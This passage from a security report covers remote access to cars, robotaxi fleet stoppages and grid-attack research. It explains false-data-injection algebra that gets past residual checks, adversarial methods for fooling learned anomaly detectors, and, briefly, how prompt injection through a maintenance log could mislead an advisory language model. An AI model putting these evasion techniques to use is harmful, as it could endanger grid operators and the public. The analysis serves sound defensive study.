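More recently, researchers have gained access to cars through manufacturers' websites instead of attacking the cars directly. In January 2025, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a Subaru employee website that had let them locate, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed it within a day of their report. In August 2025, Eaton Zveare described a flaw in another carmaker's portal, used by more than 1,000 American dealerships, that let Zveare unlock a consenting friend's car. These functions don't steer or brake a moving car, so the more immediate dangers were theft and stalking. But a single employee account gave access to a very large number of cars.

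These intruders were all researchers who reported what they found. Remote access has also been used maliciously, on a small scale. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could immobilise them if buyers missed payments. The former employee needed only the password to a colleague's account, and the system then worked as designed.

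### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its robotaxis drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before going. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment and that the check had worked well in smaller outages.

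Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to depots.

Such a system can clog if it is staffed for an ordinary day and many cars need help at once. Suppose that 600 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and that each request takes one staff member a minute. That makes 5 requests a minute, which 15 staff can handle easily. Now suppose that in a blackout each car asks after every 15 minutes of driving. That would make 40 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The staff can still answer only 15 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 600/15 = 40 minutes on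 average, driving for 15 of those minutes and waiting for the other 25. At any moment about 375 cars are standing still, although none of them has a fault. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real delays were probably much shorter on average, but the mechanism is the same.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and the company also counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully. Some of the 800 or so cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistook the number of stops for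 the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo at first claimed that the data were confidential, and released them only after further review.

According to SFCTA, at least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KQED reported that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and first responders moved two more.

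Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier. Stanford CIS published a related criticism. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to move them in the right order, which is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car separately.

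This fits the definition of immaturity as a gap in testing. Waymo had good evidence of how its cars handled smaller outages and junctions where the traffic lights were out, but not of how the fleet and its remote staff would cope with a blackout across a third of a city.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that the cars ask for confirmation less often. The company says it has also improved staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives gave no figures for the extra staff. At the time, it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing. Since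 July 2026, a state law has required companies operating driverless cars to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds.

The regional blackout marker should make a repeat less likely, but it is also a new input shared by many cars. If someone set it falsely or for the wrong area, many cars would become less cautious at once. The harm would probably be limited because they would still treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the ability to set the marker needs as much protection as access to the cars.

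Nobody attacked Waymo that day, but an attacker could have produced the same effect by cutting the power, without touching a vehicle. The robotaxis depended on the grid for traffic signals and depots, and on mobile networks to reach remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out some of those networks. A power cut can therefore lead to blocked roads that delay the crews responding to it.

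### Other robotaxi stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan and could not move. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that passengers were stranded for hours. The police received no reports of injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

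The police explanation, a "system failure", could mean a bad update, a crashed server or a lost connection. The event still looks like a common-mode failure, because so many cars stopped on the same evening with no citywide disruption to explain it.

The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for highly automated (Level 4) vehicles. The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), so one company's fault held back expansion across the industry.

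Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco, with different causes. In July 2026, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo's changes for blackouts would not have helped much in either case. A company can fix each cause after it occurs, but its fleet will meet untested conditions in every new city. By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

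### Chinese-built buses in Norway

Remote access raises a different problem if the organisation that legitimately controls it is under suspicion. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

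Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus could, and Yutong had access to the control system for its battery and power supply over the mobile network. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they couldn't transmit images. Outside experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and others use, and the provider fixed them. A flaw in such a platform could give a third party access even if Yutong were trustworthy.

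Yutong rejected the allegation and said that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company also said that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, and that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt.

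Ruter and Yutong disagree about whether the remote connection reaches any system the bus needs to run, but their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ruter didn't claim that Yutong could steer a bus, and a manufacturer that can reach the power supply can immobilise a vehicle without controlling its brakes. Ruter's finding carries more weight because it comes from an examination of the bus, while Yutong described its own policy. Requiring the operator to approve each update is also a weak safeguard if the operator can't inspect its contents.

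Still, Ruter described a remote shutdown by Yutong as theoretical, and did not report that Yutong had ever disabled a bus this way or intended to. Some news coverage made the finding sound more definite. Fortune (2025), for instance, reported that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVmagz, so the possibility concerns a large fleet.

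Ruter chose to restrict the access and keep the buses. The Yutong model's systems are only loosely connected to one another, and all outside communication goes through one point. The operator can therefore cut the connection, or delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter is also developing firewalls and setting stricter requirements for future purchases. It warned that this approach will become harder as buses gain driver support and automation, because the systems will be more tightly integrated. Cutting the connection would also stop a bus that needs constant contact with its manufacturer's servers to drive.

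### The US rule on Chinese and Russian components

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against connected vehicles and components with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The bureau's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the rule by saying that companies from these countries "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access". This argument concerns what a government could order a company to do, so it doesn't depend on evidence of past sabotage. Inspecting the vehicles wouldn't fully remove the risk, because a later update can change software that passed inspection.

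The rule covers the software and hardware that connect a car to outside networks, and the software for automated driving. The software restrictions apply from model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions from model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they have checked their supply chains (DLA Piper, 2026). The bureau has also issued three general authorisations that exempt certain activities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Other companies can apply for individual permission.

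The Trump administration has kept the rule. Ford applied for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus because workers in China install its American-made software, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Volvo, which the Chinese company Geely controls, received an authorisation in May 2026. In June, the department refused an application from Polestar, which Geely also controls, even though a factory in South Carolina builds one of Polestar's models (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). The department doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell what technical difference, if any, explains the different outcomes.

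Congress may soon go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the sale, manufacture and import of Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. House and Senate sponsors agreed on a text in early December 2026. Stumpf reported in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House would vote the following week, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The latest House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*.

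The sponsors' statements raise both security and trade concerns. In House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar called Chinese-made cars "rolling data collection devices" but also complained of predatory trade practices, and two other sponsors spoke almost entirely about jobs and industry. Whether or not protecting carmakers from cheap competition justifies a ban, it has no bearing on whether anyone would disable the cars, so support for the bill is weak evidence of how large the security threat is.

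Kong (2026) reported in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that new cars with driver assistance in China will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. There is a good safety reason for this, since these functions can help a manufacturer detect a dangerous fault across its fleet and correct it quickly. But a carmaker that sells the same design abroad would have to restrict those functions there, and foreign regulators would have to check the restrictions.

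The American rule also has gaps as a defence against fleet-wide attacks. It applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which leaves out heavy freight trucks and full-size buses like those that Ruter tested. It also doesn't remove flaws from vehicles made by trusted companies. Miller and Valasek hacked into a Jeep, and Curry and Shah got into Subaru's website. A hostile government that lost access through its own manufacturers could look for similar flaws in other companies' systems, although finding and keeping access this way is harder than ordering a domestic company to provide it.

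## How AI in the power grid can be misled

An intruder in a power company's network could switch off equipment, much as an intruder in a carmaker's servers could immobilise cars. The grid intruder could also leave the equipment running and falsify the readings that operators and their software act on. Grids were vulnerable to false readings long before they used many learned models. AI adds to the risk if it makes this deception easier or more damaging, which depends largely on whether a model only warns an operator or controls equipment itself.

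### Why supply must match demand

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations must generate electricity as fast as customers use it. Operators must also keep voltages within a safe range and loads low enough that no line overheats, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*.

When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the heavy spinning rotors of the generators, which slow down. The frequency of the grid, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls with them at a rate of

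f × ΔP / (2E),

where f is the frequency, ΔP is the shortfall and E is the energy stored in the rotors. Take the earlier example of a region that needs 10,000 megawatts and is 300 megawatts short. If its rotors store 40,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 300/80,000, or about 0.19 hertz, every second. Reserves have to make up the difference within seconds. If they don't, automatic relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

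Overloaded lines can also cause a blackout. Operators can't send power from a chosen station to a chosen town, because current divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics. When one line disconnects, its current moves to the others and may overload them in turn.

False information can cause either problem. An operator who underestimates demand will schedule too little generation, and one who believes an overloaded line is safe will not reduce its load.

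### What AI does in today's grids

Most of the AI that grid operators use makes predictions or raises warnings, and a person or a conventional program decides what to do. Automatic control is more common for small equipment such as batteries and solar panels. Machine-learning software that switches transmission lines is still mainly a research subject.

| Use | Stage in 2025 and 2026 | What happens to the output |
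| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | In use | Staff and scheduling software decide which power stations to run |
| Detecting anomalies | In use | Staff receive an alert, though some tools could also block a connection |
| Advising operators | Early use, mostly for maintenance | A person decides |
| Controlling batteries and solar panels | Automatic control in use; learned controllers mostly in simulation | Software changes how much power the equipment supplies |
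| Switching lines | Simulation | Software would open and close circuit breakers |

Siemens Energy sells utilities a monitoring service that uses AI to detect possible intrusions. According to the energy news site Latitude Media, the service passes each anomaly to a person, with an explanation and a recommended response. Payal Thakkar of the consultancy EY told the site that most utilities don't yet trust AI to respond to threats by itself.

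Utilities have good reason to be careful with software that automatically blocks unusual connections. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, pointed out that such software is a nuisance in an office but could cut a grid off from one of its generators. An attacker might even make legitimate traffic look suspicious so that the utility's own software cuts off the generator.

A language model that gives advice would be vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone could plant a sentence in a maintenance log that leads the model to recommend the wrong repair or switching operation. According to CISA's guidance, these models were used mostly in business networks, so for now a person would normally have to accept the bad advice before it had a physical effect.

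Batteries and solar panels leave less time for a person to intervene. A virtual power plant is a fleet of small devices, often in people's homes, that one company coordinates as if they were a single power station. Its software instructs each device to supply or absorb power, without a person approving each instruction.

Grid operators can relieve an overload cheaply by switching lines to redirect power instead of paying a generator to change its output. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) notes that modern grids already contain remotely controllable circuit breakers, many of which can withstand tens of thousands of operations, but that operators make little use of this flexibility. Choosing the best combination of switches is a very hard mathematical problem, so researchers have turned to machine learning.

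### How control centres check their meters

Meters don't measure everything that operators need to know, and every reading is slightly wrong. Control centres therefore use state estimation, which infers the condition of the whole network from the imperfect readings. In its simplified linear form, the model is

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H describes what each meter would show for any state. H depends on which lines are connected and their electrical properties.

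A network normally has more meters than unknowns, so the software looks for the state x̂ that best fits all the readings. It then subtracts the readings expected for that state, Hx̂, from the actual readings, z. The differences, r = z − Hx̂, are the residuals. If they are too large overall, the software reports bad data.

For example, suppose two identical lines run side by side and each carries x megawatts. One meter measures the first line, another measures the second, and a third measures the total. Then H = (1, 1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is

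x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6.

| Readings | Estimate x̂ | Residuals | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 10, 20) | 10 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (12, 10, 20) | 10.33 | (1.67, −0.33, −0.67) | 3.33 |
| (12, 12, 24) | 12 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The first row shows unaltered readings. In the second, someone has changed only the first meter's reading, so the three no longer agree. Whether this triggers an alarm depends on how accurate the meters normally are. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, the software divides 3.33 by 0.5² and gets 13.3. Ordinary meter errors would produce a result above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a check set at that level raises an alarm.

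In the third row, someone has changed all three readings. The readings agree exactly with one another, so the residuals are zero again, even though the estimate is wrong by 2 megawatts.

### Why consistent lies pass the check

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a network of any size. Suppose an attacker adds an error of the form a = Hc to the readings, where c is any change that the attacker wants to make to the estimated state. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residuals are

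(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly the same as before. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. In the example, c = 2 and a = (2, 2, 4). The attack works because the residual check tests only whether the readings are consistent with some possible state of the grid, and the attacker has supplied readings for a state that is possible but false.

The check also allows small inconsistencies because real meters are imperfect. In the example, an attacker who controls only the first meter could raise its reading by up to about 1.3 megawatts without triggering an alarm, provided the other readings were exact. This would move the estimate by only 0.2 megawatts, and large errors would require coordinated changes to multiple readings.

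To make those changes, an attacker must know H, including which lines are in service, and be able to alter the right readings, either at the meters or on their way to the control centre. H changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only control centres have it. Many of the meters are in protected substations. In the three-meter example, securing any one meter prevents the attack, because the attacker can't keep all three readings consistent by altering only the other two.

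In a larger network, an attacker may need to alter only a few meters, because each meter's reading depends mainly on nearby conditions and a false state in one place affects only a small group of readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test network with 300 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. To give one state variable a chosen false value, an attacker usually had to alter only 10 of the network's 1,122 meters. In about a tenth of a second, an ordinary PC could find a false pattern that involved no more than four meters, so access and up-to-date knowledge of the grid are bigger obstacles than the calculation.

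These simulations used the linear model, which becomes less accurate on large networks. The results also don't show how much damage a false estimate would do. At the time of the study, staff usually took part in decisions based on the estimate, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

This weakness comes from the algebra of a standard estimation method and does not involve AI. It would remain even if a utility removed every learned model from its control centre.

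### What learned detectors add

A learned detector can check whether the estimated state is plausible, which the residual check ignores. Readings of (12, 12, 24) may be consistent, but if those two lines have never carried 12 megawatts at three in the morning, a model trained on past readings could flag them. In simulations from *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), learned detectors caught nearly all attacks of the a = Hc kind when they had trained on examples.

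One way around such a detector is to combine the algebra with an adversarial example, as *LESSON* (2024) does for a deep-learning detector that tries to identify where the false readings are. The attacker searches for a change c such that

D(z + Hc) = "normal",

where D is the learned detector. Any false readings of this form pass the residual check automatically, so the search can concentrate on deceiving D.

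An attacker has less freedom against a power grid than against a camera. In a grid with 591 readings and 235 unknowns, the attacker has 591 numbers to alter, but false readings that stay consistent with one another can vary in only 235 independent ways. The attacker also has to know a good deal about the detector or rely on a substitute model, an approach that often worked poorly against the road-sign systems of real cars.

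Attackers can also train a model to produce the false readings directly. Liu, Wu and Liu tested three generators on simulated networks of 14 and 118 buses, using demand patterns from Texas. The first predicted all the readings from a small subset. The second was an autoencoder, which compresses the readings into a few numbers and rebuilds them. The third added a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake data and another is trained to tell it from real data.

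These generators need old meter records but, unlike the older attack, no knowledge of H. They make the attack harder in another way, because the simulated attacker replaced every reading instead of a handful.

The researchers created 8,000 snapshots of each network under normal conditions and used 5,600 for training. They measured how often the standard residual check caught the fake readings, and how well three learned detectors performed after training only on the older kind of attack. The detectors' F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

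| Network and generator | Caught by standard check | Best learned detector (F1) | Caught by two-sided check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 buses, prediction from a subset | 3% | 0.63 | 93% |
| 14 buses, autoencoder | 1% | 0.68 | 89% |
| 14 buses, adversarial network | 5% | 0.56 | 92% |
| 118 buses, prediction from a subset | 4% | 0.69 | 99% |
| 118 buses, autoencoder | 5% | 0.60 | 99% |
| 118 buses, adversarial network | 2% | 0.56 | 99% |

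The standard check flagged about 4.5% of genuine readings, and it flagged these attacks no more often. The learned detectors had scored at least 0.96 on the attacks they were trained on. On the new attacks, the neural-network detector scored zero in all six cases, and only one of the three detector types scored above zero on the larger power network. A utility that had tested its detector only against the older attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection.

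The last column shows a simple remedy that needs no AI. Real meter readings contain random errors, but the generators reproduced only the predictable part, so their fake readings were too consistent. The typical sum of squared residuals, weighted by meter accuracy, was between 4 and 44 times smaller than normal. The standard check misses this because it raises an alarm only when the residuals are too large. When Liu, Wu and Liu added an alarm for residuals that were too small, they caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine readings.

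The check's performance against an attacker who knew about it is less clear, because the study left out attackers who adapt. An obvious adaptation would be to add realistic random errors to the fake readings. Stopping the generator's training early did not help the attacker, because the crude fakes had large residuals and the standard check started to catch them. The two-sided check was also weaker when the simulated meter errors didn't follow the usual bell curve or were related to one another, catching between 70% and 88% of attacks in those tests.

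The study also provides little evidence about physical damage. In one set of attacks on the smaller network, the error in the estimated readings was typically 1.38 times as large as the change to the input, so state estimation did not filter out the change. But an attacker who wants to hide an overloaded line has to cause a specific error in those readings, not just any error.

Learned detectors can also fail when the grid's layout changes. When a line goes out of service, H changes and so does the pattern of normal readings. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, report that a detector trained on raw readings "collapses" after such a change unless someone retrains it. A rule based on the residuals kept an average F1 above 0.98 across changed layouts of four test networks. Operators often disconnect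 lines for maintenance, so routine work can put a detector in conditions it wasn't tested in, and an attacker who knew the maintenance schedule could time an attack to match.

A deceived detector does harm if staff relax other checks because they trust it, or if it can disconnect equipment by itself. Otherwise, the operator is no worse off than without a detector.

### False inputs to a demand forecast

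Unlike state estimation, forecasting uses some inputs from outside the power company. Demand depends on the weather, so a forecasting model needs predicted temperatures, often from a commercial or public service. Someone who altered those temperatures could influence the generation schedule without entering the control network.

Suppose that on a hot day, each extra degree adds 200 megawatts of demand for air conditioning. The evening will be 34°C, and the region will need 10,000 megawatts. If a false weather feed gives 30°C, the demand forecast will be 800 megawatts too low, causing the 300-megawatt shortfall in the earlier example.

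A simple formula from the 1980s would make the same mistake if given the same temperature. A learned model is a greater weakness if an attacker can exploit the way it combines many inputs. Suppose a model uses 50 weather values for different places and hours, and an error within the normal range for any one of them moves the forecast by at most 16 megawatts. As with the pixels of an image, an attacker who pushed every value in the harmful direction could move the forecast by 50 × 16 = 800 megawatts, far more than random errors would, without making any single value look strange.

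These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would need to control many inputs and know roughly how the model responds to each. A utility that compared two weather services would notice a consistent difference between them. Actual demand would also start to exceed the forecast as the day went on, so operators could start more power stations or buy electricity from neighbours. The attack would work best when spare capacity was already scarce and power stations needed many hours to start. At other times, it would probably only raise costs.

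A forecast that is too high is safer for customers than one that is too low, but it makes the utility pay for power stations it doesn't need. Someone who trades electricity could profit from knowing about the error in advance, and an attacker with that motive would want the grid to keep running.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller acts on its inputs directly, so an attacker who falsifies them may be able to cause a physical action. The most ambitious examples are agents that switch transmission lines. They learn by trying many actions in a simulator and receiving a reward for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. The French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions for such agents in 2019.

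*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes agents trained on a simulated network with 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. An agent could reconnect equipment within a substation or switch a line on or off, and it had to keep the network running for 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Without intervention, the network ran for 10.5% of that time on average. The best agent, which searched sequences of actions before choosing one, kept it running for 98.43%.

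The result shows how much switching could achieve on a small network, but not how the agent would behave under attack, because the simulations varied supply and demand without falsifying the agent's readings. By this report's definition, the agent would be immature if it controlled a real grid today.

An attacker might try to influence the agent through two features of its design. The standard version acts only when a line reaches 98% of its limit. If a line were at 102% but false readings put it at 95%, the agent would do nothing. If the line were at 90% and the readings showed 99%, the agent might reconfigure a healthy network. Agents also learned faster and more consistently when they received only the load on each line than when they received every available measurement, but leaving out the other measurements removes information that might contradict a false line load.

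A human operator who relied on the same false readings could make the same mistakes, but might hesitate because a colleague at the substation had reported something different or because the action seemed odd for a quiet Sunday. An agent acts within its five-minute cycle, using only the inputs its designers gave it. Frequent switching would also keep changing H, making it harder for learned detectors to recognise normal readings.

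In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller against an adversary, although its job was to detect attacks, not to supply power. The company that runs a virtual power plant usually doesn't know the layout of the local network, so it lacks the matrix H needed for the usual residual check. The researchers at Argonne National Laboratory designed a check that works without H.

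The controller makes small, secret changes to the output of some batteries or solar panels and looks for the effect on the voltage at others. If the change in power is ΔP and the change in reactive power (which supports voltage but does no useful work) is ΔQ, the voltage should change by about

ΔV ≈ x_p ΔP + x_q ΔQ,

plus some random variation. The controller estimates x_p and x_q from earlier responses. Suppose a battery briefly supplies 10 extra kilowatts and the voltage next door normally rises by 0.3 volts. If the reported voltage doesn't move, someone may be replaying old data or blocking the commands. An attacker who doesn't know when the changes will happen can't easily fake the right response.

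A fixed pattern of changes would become predictable, so a reinforcement learning agent varies their size and timing. It also models the attacker as an opponent who chooses among several kinds of attack and reacts to the defence. Algikar and colleagues tested the system on simulated local networks of 13 and 123 buses. They report that it detected attacks effectively when the controller was uncertain about the type of attacker and when the network's layout changed.

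This is encouraging for the defence of small devices, but it doesn't show whether a learned controller can be trusted with the grid. The simulated attackers falsified measurements and interfered with commands. An attacker could also study the learning agent and look for conditions in which it chooses weak tests. Algikar and colleagues acknowledge more generally that subtle or intermittent attacks can evade a policy that stops adapting after training, and that false measurements can mislead learned detectors and controllers.

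### Ordinary intrusion is often easier

Most attacks that mislead AI in the power grid require access that would also let an intruder attack the grid in simpler ways. Anyone who can rewrite the readings from a substation already has access to the power company's communications, and may be able to send commands or disable the control computers. The attackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control systems, without needing to deceive a model.

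Attacks in the summer of 2026 support this objection. In July, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) credits the story to the *Telegraph*, which blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The government confirmed the incident but did not formally attribute it to anyone. According to the *Financial Times*, the site was a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when the grid needs extra power.

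The attack had a negligible effect on the grid. Envirotec's *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) reported that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny". The plant was so small that its operator had no legal duty to report the attack.

Officials have not disclosed how the attackers got in, as a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ also told Zorz (2026) in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. So no public evidence shows whether the plant used AI or whether the attackers deceived an AI component. The known facts can be explained without such deception, because an intruder who reaches a generator's control equipment can stop it without knowing anything about machine learning.

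The attacks on American water systems in the same period were better documented. They affected dozens of wastewater plants in 12 states and caused flooding and loss of water pressure. According to The Next Web, most or all of them involved small, internet-connected industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Nobody has established a link with the British incident. After that incident, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published new advice on protecting control devices, and TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* warned that a single device visible from the internet can be enough for an attack.

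Small power plants matter little individually but could matter a great deal together, and Britain has thousands of small energy sites. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* quotes Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an industrial security company, warning that attacks like the British one are often "very repeatable". The December 2025 attack in Poland also targeted distributed energy resources of this kind, according to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator.

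Home solar equipment is an even easier target. Zonouz's team at Georgia Tech searches the internet for vulnerable solar panels and inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for use on the grid. Many still have the manufacturer's default password, and some have no password. Zonouz told Latitude Media that anyone can connect to them and make them supply more or less power. The article doesn't give the number of exposed devices, so it is hard to judge how much power an attacker could control.

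If each inverter supplies 5 kilowatts on a sunny day, an attacker would have to switch off 60,000 of them to remove 300 megawatts. Switching them off one at a time would be slow, although software could automate it. An attacker who broke into the servers of a manufacturer or a virtual power plant could reach that many devices at once, which is the same kind of common-mode failure seen in robotaxis.

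The solar equipment was vulnerable because it had a missing or default password, not because of AI. The Georgia Tech researchers used AI to help find such devices. Replacing utilities' AI software would leave the inverters just as exposed.

### Where AI changes the attacker's options

Ordinary intrusion is the more serious threat to grids today, but AI still matters. An attacker who can stop a generator may still prefer to falsify readings, which, unlike a shutdown, can go unnoticed for days. Once an attacker is inside the network, learned models can also affect how much damage follows.

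Forecasting is the most likely new route for an attack, because its inputs include data that the power company doesn't control. AI is only partly responsible for this, since older forecasting methods also use weather data. But a complicated model may also respond strongly to a combination of small input changes that no engineer would have thought to test. Reserve generating capacity and human corrections limit the harm as long as utilities keep them.

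Machine-learning detectors mostly do not change what an attacker can access. An attacker must already be able to falsify readings before a detector can miss the false ones. A utility would create a new danger mainly by letting the detector disconnect equipment automatically.

Learned controllers could increase the effect of an old attack, the falsifying of grid readings. If a controller can operate breakers without a person's approval, an intruder could use false readings to make it do so, without needing command access. A virtual power plant that used one learned model for 60,000 batteries could repeat the same mistake in all of them within seconds.

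For transmission grids, this risk is still in the future because the switching agents run in simulators. Small devices are a more immediate concern because software already controls them without a person's approval, and many of their owners have weaker security than a large utility. A developer could add a learned controller to a fleet of these devices in an ordinary software update, without installing new equipment that a regulator or grid operator would notice.

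## Telling an attack from an accident

Investigators have to establish that a power grid or a fleet of vehicles was attacked before they can ask who did it. A circuit breaker opens the same way whether an intruder, a faulty sensor or a tired technician triggered it. Investigators therefore work backwards from the result, and they may have less evidence if a learned model made the decision.

### What ordinary equipment records

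When ordinary equipment fails, investigators look for signs of an intruder, such as logins from unfamiliar addresses, commands that no employee remembers sending, and programs that differ from the manufacturer's copies. They also look for signs of an accident, such as a worn part, a mistyped setting, or a repair that ended minutes before the failure. A specific fault is usually stronger evidence of an accident than a failure to find an intruder, although an intruder may have caused the fault.

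Independent physical records are especially useful because false meter readings that agree with one another look normal in the control centre's archive. If recorders at neighbouring companies show a voltage swing that the archive lacks, investigators know that something corrupted the archive.

The control engineer Joe Weiss wrote in Control Global's *Misguided response to the Norwegian Dam and Oldsmar "cyberattacks"* (2025) that older industrial devices often can't store forensic evidence. He described a city where a control system wrongly moved a valve and caused flooding without setting off an alarm. It is unclear whether this was a glitch or a hack.

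Weiss thinks security specialists both call accidents attacks and dismiss real computer-related incidents as glitches. Scepticism about attacks can also be mistaken. The article treated an April 2025 incident at a Norwegian dam as an unproven attack, but a month after the article was published, the head of Norway's police security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening the dam's valve.

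### What learned models make harder

When a conventional controller opens a valve, an engineer can find the rule that opened it and the reading that triggered the rule. A learned model has no such readable rule. Investigators may see that a camera image went in and "no obstacle" came out, but that record would look the same whether the model made an ordinary mistake or an adversarial example fooled it.

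Investigators can sometimes tell an attack from an accident if they have the exact image the model received, the same version of the model, and a good idea of how the scene looked without the alteration. In the earlier simplified model, a deliberately chosen change moved the score about 300 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically did. Noise would almost never move the score that far, so such a result would be close to proof of an attack.

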